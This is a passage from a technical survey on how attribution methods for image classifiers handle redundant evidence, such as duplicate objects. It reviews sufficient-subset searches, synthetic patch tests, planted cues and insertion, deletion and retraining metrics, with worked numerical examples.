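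To find another subset, the program hides the first one permanently and repeats both passes on the rest of the picture. It stops when the remaining pixels no longer reach the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the three-region example runs as follows:

| Round | Regions available | Order of hiding | Subset found | Score of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | a, c, b | {b} | 1.0 |
| 2 | a, c | c, a | {a} | 0.4 |

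As before, the tie in the first step goes to a. The procedure then finds both copies and stops, because c alone scores only 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, it finds {b, c} in the first round and then stops, because a alone scores 0.6. It never finds dog a, although a could replace b. Collecting disjoint subsets therefore finds copies only if they don't depend on the same other evidence.

Testing every pixel at every step is too slow for large pictures. Carter and colleagues estimate that finding one subset of a 299-by-299-pixel ImageNet picture this way would take about 4 billion runs of the network. Instead, at each step they use one gradient to rank all the remaining pixels and then hide 100 of them. This takes about 900 gradient computations per subset, and one to two minutes for 32 pictures.

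The shortcut can make the subsets larger than necessary, for example when a picture contains copies. Under the smooth either-or rule, both dogs have a gradient of zero in the full picture. If the program hides two regions per step, it hides both dogs together and leaves c for last. On the way back it uncovers c, which scores 0.4, and then both dogs at once. The subset is then the whole picture, even though one dog would have reached 0.6.

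### Sufficient pixels that mean nothing to people

Redundant evidence can be a set of scattered pixels as well as a second object. Carter and colleagues kept only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture, chosen by backward selection, and set the rest to zero. A ResNet-18 that classified 95.2% of the full pictures correctly reached 94.8% on these pixels. Four people who tried to classify 100 such pictures averaged 19.2%, where guessing would give 10%. With half of the pixels visible, they averaged 68.2%.

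On ImageNet, an Inception-v3 network needed on average about 9% of an image's pixels to reach at least 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the edges of the images. In a photograph of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and in photographs labelled "traffic light" and "street sign", they lay in the sky.

Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation* and conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But a sufficient subset shows only that those pixels would have been enough on their own. The traffic light may also be sufficient, in which case the sky is redundant. To show that the network depended on the sky, one would have to hide it and see the confidence fall.

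Choosing between equally good subsets can also create a pattern that has little to do with the network. For ResNet-20, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom edge of CIFAR-10 images. When Carter and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to break ties, the cluster moved towards the centre.

The scattered pixels may carry real information about the class, or they may only exploit the quirks of one network. A ResNet-18 had 25.8% accuracy on pixels chosen with another, separately trained ResNet-18, which suggests that the pixels depend on one network's quirks. However, Carter and colleagues report that new networks trained only on such pixels do well on test pictures reduced in the same way, and conclude that the pixels contain patterns that hold across the dataset.

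Their results leave some doubt about that conclusion. ResNet-20 reached 92.5% when trained on full pictures, but 94.9% when trained on the 5% of pixels chosen with ResNet-18. A network is unlikely to do better with a twentieth of each picture unless the choice of pixels itself helps. Backward selection keeps the pixels that favour the class ResNet-18 predicted, so the new network may partly have learned to infer that prediction from the chosen pixels.

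The experiment leaves the number of alternatives open, because Carter and colleagues computed only one subset for each CIFAR-10 picture.

### MULTEX and the search without a grid

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening's program, *MULTEX*, searches for separate regions without a fixed grid and needs only the network's outputs. By default, a region is sufficient if the original label stays on top, whatever its confidence. The program takes four steps:

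1. It estimates the degree of responsibility of each pixel, the measure based on how many other regions must go before this one matters. To do so, it tests large random pieces of the picture, subdivides the important ones, and repeats the process with different pieces.
2. It places a circular "searchlight" at random and shows the network only the pixels inside. If the label doesn't return, it enlarges the circle a few times, then moves it towards pixels with higher responsibility and starts again at the original size.
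3. When a circle is sufficient, it uncovers the pixels inside one by one, most responsible first, and stops when the label returns.
4. After many searchlights, it keeps the largest group of regions in which no pair overlaps by more than a set limit.

The overlap of two regions is twice their shared area divided by the sum of their areas. If a, b and c are equal in area, the regions {a, c} and {b, c} have an overlap of 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, so any overlap limit of at least 0.5 keeps both.

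Chockler and colleagues tested MULTEX on three networks and three collections of photographs, and compared it with structured attention graphs. Their counts for about 3,900 ImageNet photographs give the following shares with at least two regions that don't overlap:

| Network | MULTEX, label stays on top | MULTEX, also 90% of the confidence | Structured attention graphs, 90% of the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
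| ResNet-50 | 92% | 48% | 30% |
| ConvNeXt | 98% | 13% | 28% |
| Vision transformer | 31% | 5% | 10% |

The number of sufficient regions depends more on the confidence threshold than on the choice of program. For ConvNeXt, nearly every photograph had several regions that each preserved the label, but only about one in eight had several that also preserved 90% of the confidence. Chockler and colleagues infer that ConvNeXt needs few pixels to assign a class but many to reach high confidence. The vision transformer had the fewest alternative regions under every condition.

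Chockler and colleagues write that MULTEX consistently finds more regions than structured attention graphs, but at the 90% threshold this is true only for ResNet-50. They object that a structured attention graph can include a region for which another class scores higher. For example, the predicted class might score 0.3 on the full image and 0.27 on the region, while another class scores 0.4 on that region. But this problem affected only about 6% of photographs for ResNet-50 and 1% for ConvNeXt, so it can't account for ConvNeXt's 28%. The searchlight may be part of the reason, because a circle can easily isolate one dog but has to become very large to include both a dog and a lead on the far wall. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that scattered regions are difficult for it.

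Their objection is stronger at low thresholds. On VGG-19, structured attention graphs found several regions in 17% of photographs at a threshold of 90%, 37% at 40% and 61% at 10%. At 10%, the original label still ranked first in only a fifth of the results. The 17% is close to Shitole and colleagues' 18% for VGGNet, so that estimate seems fairly robust.

MULTEX took about 15 seconds per photograph, and structured attention graphs took about 10. MULTEX's regions were smaller, at about 8% of the picture compared with 14%. Part of this difference probably comes from the grid, since a region made of whole patches includes pixels that the prediction doesn't depend on. Smaller regions leave more room for others, which can raise the count even if the network treats the picture the same way.

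ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "tennis racket", and two of the alternative regions that MULTEX found contained part of the racket. A third showed part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25, slightly above the 0.23 of the other two. A single map might have marked only the racket.

### How one picture can have one region or four

The effect of the threshold is easy to follow in the copy-counting example, where the confidence was 0.06 with one dog visible, 0.57 with two, 0.97 with three and 0.998 with all four. If a region may consist of several dogs, the counts are:

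| Share of the full confidence to keep | Dogs needed | Minimal sufficient sets | Sets without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 4 | 1 |

All four dogs contribute equally to the logit in every row. A count of one region at the 90% threshold therefore means that no two separate groups of dogs can each supply enough evidence, not that the picture lacks copies. Four regions at the 5% threshold don't make three of the dogs redundant, because removing three would lower the confidence from 0.998 to 0.06.

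The count also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. Shitole and colleagues normally used black, but when they used a strongly blurred version of the picture instead, small regions were enough in more photographs. They suspect that the artificial edges of black patches lower the network's confidence. But blur can leave some evidence behind, so *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* recommends checking that confidence in the fully blurred picture is close to zero.

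Kelly and Chockler point out that if the fill alone produces the original label, the only minimal sufficient region is the empty one, no matter how many dogs the picture contains.

### Regions that are both sufficient and necessary

One can also look for a single region that contains enough of all the alternatives, instead of listing them. Kelly and Chockler call a region *complete* if the classifier gives the original label to the region alone but not to the rest of the picture. As before, the region must be minimal.

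If the label in the three-region example is "dog" whenever the score is at least 0.6, the minimal complete region is {a, b}, which scores 0.6 when visible and lowers the score to 0.4 when hidden. If the region must also keep 90% of the full score, the minimal complete region is the whole picture. The set {a, c} scores 1.0 but is not complete, because hiding it leaves b, which still gives "dog".

Complete regions can't serve as separate alternatives. Kelly and Chockler prove that any two of them overlap if uncovering more of a picture never makes the classifier drop the label. Real classifiers can violate this condition, as with the ladybug photograph that was briefly labeled a newt. For such classifiers, a list of minimal sufficient regions also doesn't reliably show which larger combinations are sufficient. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a stricter kind of sufficiency, in which the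 classifier must give the same label whatever else is visible besides the region.

Their program finds complete regions by adding pixels to an empty picture in order of responsibility and hiding the same pixels in a copy of the original. It stops when the classifier gives the first picture the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the second. The program can then add *adjustment pixels* until the confidence equals that for the original picture.

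In the earlier washbasin photograph, the small sufficient region had a confidence of only 0.04. The complete region had a confidence of 0.757, higher than the full photograph's, and hiding that region changed the label to "toilet seat". Adding adjustment pixels to bring the confidence back down to 0.6 extended the region to 82% of the picture.

Some evidence for an object can remain in an image even after the predicted label changes. When the program hid the complete region in a photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 predicted "guenon", another monkey. The rest of the picture still contained evidence for a monkey, but not enough to identify the species. If the classes had been broader, the complete region would have had to be larger.

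Kelly and Chockler tested ResNet50, MobileNet and a small Swin transformer on the same three collections as MULTEX. The program took about 6 seconds per picture for the two convolutional networks and 16 for the transformer. On average, a sufficient region covered about 4% of the picture, while a complete region with exactly the original confidence covered about 53%. Only part of this difference comes from redundancy, because matching the confidence to four decimal places can require many pixels that have little to do with a second copy of the evidence.

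When rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM replaced the responsibility ranking, the sufficient regions varied widely in size. LIME's covered about 14% of the picture, and Grad-CAM's ranged from about 5% for ResNet50 to 61% for the transformer. The complete regions with the original confidence were much closer in size, at 54% for LIME and 59% for Grad-CAM, probably because each ranking can lead to a different sufficient region, whereas a complete region must include part of every alternative.

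## What do the methods do when two patches are built to be equally sufficient?

In a photograph of two dogs, we rarely know whether each dog alone is enough for the classifier, so an uneven map could come from the network or from the attribution method. To avoid this problem, Khakzar and colleagues generated pairs of patches in which each patch alone produced the same output as both together. They also generated patches that had no effect on that output, then ran nine attribution methods on the results. Extremal perturbations, which searches for a small region that keeps the score high, tended to mark only one patch of a pair. Most other methods marked both, but several also marked patches that had no effect.

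### How to build the patches

Each picture starts as random noise, which stands for "nothing there". The network, a ResNet trained on ImageNet, stays fixed while an optimiser changes the pixels of two patches, A and B. Let f(A) be the output for a chosen class when only A is present, and f(both) the output when both are. The optimiser reduces two losses at once:

loss for A = (distance of f(A) from a target value) + (f(both) − f(B))²

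loss for B = (distance of f(B) from the same target) + (f(both) − f(A))²

If both losses reach zero, all three outputs equal the target. With a target of 10, for example, the output is 10 with A alone, with B alone and with both.

A *null patch* has no effect on the output under study, but it isn't blank, because the optimiser makes it activate a different class. If N is the null patch and A is now a single useful patch, the loss is

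loss for N = (loss for activating the other class) + (f(A and N) − f(A))² + (f(N) − f(neither))²

The two squared terms cover the only possible cases: adding N next to A and adding N to plain noise. N changes nothing in either case, so by the Shapley value's dummy property it should get no credit for A's class.

Optimising pixels directly often leads to trivial solutions, so Khakzar and colleagues generated each patch with an untrained network and optimised that network's weights instead. They also moved the patches during optimisation so that the result would not depend on one location.

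The patches meet these conditions only approximately. Khakzar and colleagues found that, across 1,000 pictures, removing a patch changed the output by about 7% on average when it should have had no effect. This could matter for integrated gradients, which can give a slightly weaker copy no credit if the network responds only to the stronger one.

The pairs may also behave less like two dogs in a photograph than they seem to. A ResNet averages its local logits, so a second patch would normally raise the logit about as much as the first. If f is the logit, as the paper's notation suggests, two patches can produce the same logit as one only if adding a patch lowers local logits outside its own area. There is no reason to expect a second dog to have this effect.

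### The scores of the nine methods

This section introduces four of the nine methods. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but drops negative values while passing back through the network. FullGrad combines the gradients and constants of all layers. DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values by passing contributions backwards from layer to layer. IBA replaces features inside the network with noise and keeps the smallest region that preserves the information needed for the prediction.

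The two-patch score is the correlation, across pictures, between the total credit in patch A and the total credit in patch B. It runs from −1 to 1, and Khakzar and colleagues treat higher values as better. For the null-patch score, lower is better.

| Method | Two-patch score | Null-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
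| DeepSHAP | 0.221 | 1.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| FullGrad | −0.130 | 1.00 |
| IBA | −0.223 | 0.211 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.571 | 0.452 |
| Extremal perturbations | −0.680 | 0.047 |

Guided backpropagation has by far the highest two-patch score, but Khakzar and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that it divides credit fairly. It also gives a lot of credit to the null patch, so it probably highlights both copies because it highlights almost anything with structure. They cite earlier work that found guided backpropagation largely reconstructs the image instead of explaining the prediction.

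In another experiment that supports the warning, Khakzar and colleagues put patches for two different classes in one picture and checked whether the attribution map changed when they switched the target class. A score of 0 means all the credit moves from one patch to the other, and 1 means the map stays the same. Guided backpropagation scored 0.56 and FullGrad 0.93, compared with 0.18 for Grad-CAM and 0.04 for extremal perturbations.

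Extremal perturbations did much worse when the picture contained only one patch and that patch did not affect the class being explained. They still tended to mark the patch, and only Grad-CAM reliably avoided it. The low null-patch score for extremal perturbations may therefore depend on the picture also containing a useful patch to mark.

The null-patch scores are better for ranking methods than as exact quantities. Khakzar and colleagues define the score as the null patch's share of all credit, but their printed formula adds up the credit in the useful patch. A share also shouldn't exceed 1 unless some credits are negative. If the score were the null patch's credit divided by the useful patch's, FullGrad's score of 1.00 would mean that both patches received equal credit, which fits FullGrad's failure to distinguish classes.

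A high null-patch score also doesn't always mean the method made a mistake. The patch is built to have no effect as a whole, but its individual pixels may have effects that cancel out. If some pixels raise the output by 5 in total and the others lower it by 5, a map of absolute values gives the patch 10 units of credit. Integrated gradients also depends on how the network responds to partly faded patches, which the losses don't control.

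### What the correlation can and can't show

The two-patch score measures whether the credits of the two patches rise and fall together, which is different from whether they are equal. Three invented methods show the difference. Each cell gives the credit for A and then for B:

| Method's behaviour | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90 to 10, total varies | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.8, 0.2 | 2.7, 0.3 | 1 |
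| Almost even, total fixed | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.49, 0.51 | −1 |
| All to one patch, total fixed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1 |

The method that splits credit unevenly gets the best possible score, while the one that splits it almost evenly gets the worst, the same as the method that ignores one patch completely.

To see why, let S be the sum of the two credits in a picture and D the difference between them. The covariance of the two credits, which determines the sign of the correlation, is

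covariance = (variance of S − variance of D) / 4

The score is positive if the total varies more from picture to picture than the difference does. If the credits of A and B vary by the same amount, which seems likely since the patches are made in the same way, the score itself is

correlation = (variance of S − variance of D) / (variance of S + variance of D)

For guided backpropagation, a score of 0.703 means the variance of the total was about 5.7 times that of the difference. For extremal perturbations, the variance of the difference was about 5.3 times that of the total. These ratios don't measure the average split.

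This matters most for methods with a fixed total. The credits from integrated gradients add up to the rise in the output from the baseline, and the construction is meant to keep the output constant. If the noise picture were the baseline, the total would hardly vary, and even tiny differences between the patches would push the score towards −1. The score was 0.212, so the total did vary, perhaps because of a different baseline or absolute values. The score is weak evidence that integrated gradients divides credit less evenly than guided backpropagation.

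Extremal perturbations fixes how much of the image the mask may show, so showing more of A leaves less room for B. Its correlation score would therefore be strongly negative even if it always showed about half of each patch. Khakzar and colleagues conclude from this score that the method tends to select one patch. The sample maps support that conclusion, as does the method's goal of finding a small sufficient region, but the correlation alone does not establish it.

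Rescaling can also create a negative score. Suppose a program scales every map so that the brighter patch gets 1 and the other gets a random value between 0 and 1. If each patch is equally likely to be the brighter one, the correlation between their values is −0.6, even though the dimmer patch averages 0.5. Grad-CAM++ scored close to this, at −0.571, which is surprisingly low for a method designed to mark repeated objects. Khakzar and colleagues don't discuss this result. Scaling can't be the whole explanation, though, because programs usually scale Grad-CAM maps in the same way, and Grad-CAM scored 0.243.

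The correlation also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the credits. The plain gradient's correlation of 0.310 would be the same if all its credits were a thousand times smaller, so the experiment can't test the prediction that the gradient gives little credit to either of two redundant copies.

A more direct measure would be the less-credited patch's share of the pair's credit, averaged over all pictures. It would be 10% for the lopsided method, about 49% for the almost even one and 0% for the one that gives one patch no credit. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score for data with duplicated features, such as readings from duplicate sensors. The score compares the attribution before and after merging the duplicates, and equals 1 when merging changes nothing.

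Together, the results give good evidence that several popular methods credit a patch that, as a whole, has no effect. They also make it likely that extremal perturbations marks one copy at a time. They don't show that any of the nine methods divides credit equally.

### Two copies, of which only one counts

A map that marks both copies is right when either copy can produce the output. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) built a case where such a map is wrong. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid, with the same class at the top left and the bottom right. The network processed each photograph separately, and each had its own classification head, so the score for the top-left photograph could not depend on the other three.

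The measure is the share of positive credit that falls on the correct photograph. A uniform map scores 0.25, and a map that splits its credit equally between the two photographs of the same class scores 0.5. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 attributions per method on VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ marked both photographs of the class, although only one could affect the score, because they use a single weight per feature map, which Draelos and Carin criticised. Layer-CAM, which weights each position separately, avoided the error. Integrated gradients and the plain gradient were almost perfect because the gradient is zero for any photograph not connected to the score. RISE gave some credit to neighbouring photographs because its random masks often reveal parts of several at once.

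This casts doubt on Grad-CAM's good result in the null-patch test. Khakzar and colleagues designed their null patch to activate a different class, so its features probably didn't match the class in question. Grad-CAM might well have given credit to a patch that had the right features but no influence on the output.

In an ordinary grid test, the network processes the whole grid at once and each photograph shows a different class, so the correct attribution is less certain. In one grid with two breeds of dog, hiding parts of either dog changed the score for the first breed, presumably because the breeds share features. A map that marks both dogs may be correct, even though the test counts credit on the second dog as an error.

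Rao and colleagues also found that much of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from the layer at which it is applied. In the ordinary grid test, integrated gradients located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM when it was also applied at the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels.

Part of the gap in null-patch scores between Grad-CAM (0.135) and integrated gradients (0.534) may also reflect the layer Grad-CAM was applied to. When Khakzar and colleagues applied Grad-CAM++ to earlier layers, its score rose from 0.45 to as much as 0.91.

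### Making a planted cue the only useful one

Another way to know the right answer is to control what the network can learn. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photographs of two bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then changed part of every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area. A network could do better than chance on new pictures only by using this change.

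Of the 100 ResNet-34 networks trained, 70 reached over 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all the credit should fall in the area that the change can affect. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best of the five methods tested, but on average it put only 69% of its credit there. A random map would have put 40% there, because the area covered 40% of the picture. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence, although its absence was just as informative.

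A planted cue should be the only useful one in the image, because redundant evidence can spoil the test. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues built a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the animal, and they treated the background as the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these pictures could classify accurately from the background alone, the animal alone or both. The background was therefore sufficient but redundant, so a map that marked the animal wasn't necessarily wrong.

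In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues deliberately gave the network two useful sources. They kept each original label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. At r = 0.5 only the planted change was useful, while at r = 1 the bird could be enough as well. With a for the network's accuracy given only the stated evidence, the Shapley value of the change is

½ × [a(change) − a(neither) + a(both) − a(bird)]

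Suppose r = 1 and the network can use either source perfectly. Its accuracy is 0.5 when it guesses and 1 when it has either source or both, so the change and the bird each get a credit of 0.25. If the network ignores the bird, a(bird) is 0.5 and the change gets the full 0.5. For an almost perfect network, the change's share of the credit can therefore be anywhere from half to all. In general, that share should be at least 1.5 − r, which is 70% when r is 0.8.

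Across 120 networks, only SHAP clearly showed the expected decline in credit as the birds became more useful, and only for watermarks. The gradient showed it to some extent in pictures that contained the watermark. For the other changes, even SHAP did not show it.

Attribution maps can also leave out evidence that matters. In one example from *FunnyBirds* (2023), a dataset of computer-generated birds made of separate parts, Grad-CAM marked fewer parts than the smallest set known to be important.

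### Usefulness or salience?

If attribution depends on what stands out visually, a method may favour the brighter of two dogs even when both matter equally to the network. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained convolutional networks in three settings:

| Training setting | Dogs with watermark | Cats with watermark | Is the watermark useful? |
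|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 80% | 20% | yes |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | no |
| No watermark | 0% | 0% | never seen |

The networks from the confounded setting used the watermark. Their probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture was 0.92 on test pictures from the same setting, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to each test picture with and without the watermark. They divided the average credit in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was usually about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever setting the network came from.

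The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. In the comparison of confounded with balanced networks, whether the watermark had been useful in training explained only 2% to 3%. The methods gave the watermark the most credit in networks trained on images without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

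Part of the effect seems to come from how programs encode brightness. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones, the networks classified about as well as before. But a gradient-based version of SHAP now gave the watermark less credit than it gave the same area without the watermark, and integrated gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks.

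This fits the formula for integrated gradients, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is 0 everywhere, the multiplier is large for bright pixels under the usual encoding and for dark pixels under the reversed one. A bright dog could then get more credit than an equally sufficient dark one. Two other methods in the study favoured the watermark under both encodings, which suggests they respond more to its edges.

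These results may not generalise far, because Clark and colleagues tested one type of convolutional network with default settings and did not include Grad-CAM or search-based methods. Even the confounded networks relied heavily on the animals, so the difference in usefulness was moderate. Zhou and colleagues found that when a watermark was the only useful cue, SHAP gave it more credit as the network's accuracy improved. A useless watermark may also deserve some credit if the network has to correct for the part of the animal that the watermark covers.

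Salience may also help explain the null-patch scores. A patch that activates another class has edges and colours that stand out from the surrounding noise, so a method that responds to visible structure would highlight it.

### Transformers and text

No one seems to have published a repeat of the two-patch test on vision transformers. *DAVE* (2026) uses a grid test to compare attribution methods on transformers, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods across eight convolutional and transformer networks on 1,000 photographs. These tests measure whether credit falls on the right object or grid cell, not how a method divides it between copies.

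The results for convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers, where patches exchange information through attention. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reports that patches on identical copies of an object gather information from different places. In 1,587 photographs, grouping patches by where they gathered information separated repeated objects with a score of 0.615, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while grouping them by their final features scored 0.289. A transformer can therefore distinguish two copies of an object internally even when their features are almost the same, but it is unclear how this affects the way attribution methods divide credit.

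The closest later experiment with planted copies used text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a model that learned to identify a user's request from a short message. The training data contained invented words, including two interchangeable ones that each indicated the same request, one that indicated a request on its own, and two that indicated a request only as a pair. The model treated the interchangeable words as redundant in every test message, but it treated the standalone word as planned in only 35% to 38% of cases, and the pair in 3% to 6%. Planting a rule in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it in that form.

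A Shapley version of the interaction term from the four-way test was best at telling these kinds of evidence apart, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 means every case is classified correctly. Such a term can identify two words as copies without dividing the credit between them.

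## Do the standard scores for attribution maps favour one way of dividing credit?

Researchers often judge an attribution map by revealing or hiding regions in the order the map ranks them and recording the classifier's confidence. Different tests of this kind favour different divisions of credit. In the three-region example, revealing regions favours a ranking that puts the second copy last, while hiding them favours one that puts the cue first. If researchers retrain the classifier after each removal, a ranking that starts with both copies can score best.

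### Insertion and deletion scores

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two most common scores, which the comparison of search-based methods also used. The *insertion score* is the classifier's average confidence as regions are added to an empty or blurred picture, highest-ranked first, and higher is better. The *deletion score* is its average confidence as regions are removed from the full picture in the same order, and lower is better.

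Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that does not depend on human judgement. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, but an attribution map that correctly highlighted the road would be marked wrong if it were compared with a hand-drawn box around the car.

The three-region example has six possible rankings, but swapping the identical copies changes nothing, so only three need checking:

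| Ranking | Score as regions appear | Insertion | Score as regions disappear | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.87 | 1.0, 0.6, 0 | 0.53 |
| a, b, c | 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.0, 0.4, 0 | 0.47 |
| c, a, b | 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.40 |

The insertion score is best for the order a, c, b because b adds nothing once a is visible. The deletion score is best for the order c, a, b because nothing can replace c, whereas hiding a alone has no effect.

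Greedy search gives one copy all the credit, which produces the ranking a, c, b. The Shapley value and integrated gradients give a and b 0.3 each and c 0.4, which produces the ranking c, a, b. The insertion score therefore favours giving one copy all the credit, and the deletion score favours equal shares.

The pattern doesn't depend on the cue being worth 0.4. Suppose the cue is worth w and the copies 1 − w. Hiding the cue first gives a deletion score of 2(1 − w)/3, and hiding both copies first gives (1 + w)/3. The first score is lower, and therefore better, when w is above 1/3. Each copy's Shapley value is (1 − w)/2, which is below w under the same condition, so the Shapley ranking always has the best deletion score here. The greedy ranking always has the best insertion score. The two rankings coincide only when the cue is worth more than half the score.

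However, both scores use only the order of the regions. Leave-one-out gives credits of 0, 0 and 0.4, which also put c first and leave the copies tied. It therefore gets the same insertion and deletion scores as the Shapley value, although it gives the copies no credit. Deletion favours the ranking that equal shares happen to produce, but it doesn't test whether the shares are right.

### Methods that optimise the test

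If a score can be computed from the classifier and the map alone, one can search for the map that maximises it. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, used beam search on a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, searching for the word ranking with the largest difference between the insertion and deletion scores. The search reached an average difference of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP, 0.481 for integrated gradients and 0.006 for a random ranking.

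When a method optimises a score directly, winning on that score mainly shows that the optimiser works. But Zhou and Shah also checked whether their maps were overfitted to the target score, and found that the maps did well on average on other metrics and were competitive in tests with known answers. The experiments covered one text model, so they don't show whether the same holds for images.

Their search also had both the best average insertion score and the best average deletion score, which they take as a sign that one ranking could be optimal for both. When an image contains copies of the same evidence, there may be no such ranking, as in the three-region example.

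For images, the two-sided objective of LIMA and PhaseWin comes close to optimising the same difference. Apart from a constant, it equals the model's score when the chosen regions are visible minus its score when they are hidden. Averaged over all steps, this is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Gu and colleagues themselves describe search-based attribution as closely aligned with these tests, so its lead over integrated gradients is partly a result of its objective.

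Axiotis and colleagues define a good attribution by the test. They compare the score from the k top-ranked regions with the best score that any k regions could achieve, and measure overall quality by the area under an insertion curve. The ranking a, c, b reaches the best possible score at every k. The ranking c, a, b reaches only two thirds of the best score with one region, and a, b, c reaches only 60% with two. This definition suits their stated aim for redundant features, which is to "pinpoint only a small number of them". Greedy PIG's high insertion-type score shows that it serves this aim, but not that giving the second copy no credit is right in general.

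Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce maps with high insertion scores. At each training step, they pick a random number k, show the classifier only the k top-ranked pixels and adjust the second network to bring the classifier's output closer to its output for the full picture. Because k is random, the average result over many steps approximates the insertion score. They report that their maps are more faithful than those of other methods, meaning that they better match the model's behaviour as measured by such curves. In the three-region example, this training would favour a, c, b or b, c, a, which place the two identical dogs at opposite ends of the ranking.

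Møller and colleagues also use "deletion" in a different sense. They hide the least important features first and measure how much the output changes. With the same fill, this gives the insertion curve in reverse, so it also favours a, c, b, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion score favours c, a, b. Good results on insertion and on Møller and colleagues' deletion score are therefore not independent evidence about how a method handles copies.

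### How far the metrics agree

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 attribution methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. Most of the metrics used to score the methods correlated only weakly with one another. Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP that works on image segments did well on some metrics, while DeepSHAP and related methods did well on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM and the segment-based SHAP benefit from their coarse maps when a metric depends on whole areas. They found no metric generally superior and recommend choosing metrics for each use.

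Their advice to compute only one of the two scores, either for hiding the most important pixels first or for hiding the least important first, doesn't suit pictures with copies. They give this advice because the two scores were closely related, but in the three-region example the two tests favour different rankings, and one score alone would not show that difference.

They also stopped the deletion test after hiding at most 15% of the pixels, to keep the pictures realistic. If two dogs fill more than 15% of a picture, the test never hides both completely, so it may never remove all the redundant evidence.

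Later results are more mixed. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, found strong correlations among five metrics of faithfulness, moderate ones for a sixth and none for two others. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that insertion, deletion and two tests based on removing pixels often rank methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that can score better than leading methods on existing metrics.

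*Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that insertion and deletion results depend strongly on the fill used to replace removed pixels, so even a single metric can give different rankings. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-colour and blurred fills, which makes them less dependent on any one fill but doesn't change what the scores favour.

*Making Sense of Dependence* found that sharper maps score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion because they add secondary evidence earlier. The paper recommends deletion because its first steps stay close to the original image. But when an image contains duplicate evidence, such as several dogs, those early steps are the least informative because they may hide only one of the dogs.

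### What retraining after removal measures

Missingness bias can distort the insertion and deletion scores too. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore proposed *remove-and-retrain*, or ROAR:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each picture with the average colour.
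3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Repeat this for several shares. A larger fall in accuracy counts as a better map.

The results show how redundant photographs are. ResNet-50 was 76.7% accurate on complete ImageNet pictures. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining but only to 63.5% with retraining.

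Retraining changes what the test measures when copies remain. Suppose a new network recognises the class perfectly from either dog (a or b) but only 70% of the time from the lead (c). Removing any one region doesn't lower accuracy, because a dog remains. Removing the first two regions also leaves a dog under the rankings a, c, b and c, a, b, so accuracy stays at 100%. Under a, b, c, only the lead remains and accuracy falls to 70%. ROAR therefore favours a, b, c, the ranking with the lowest insertion score.

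Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. They therefore test several levels of removal, and expect accuracy to drop suddenly when the last copy is gone.

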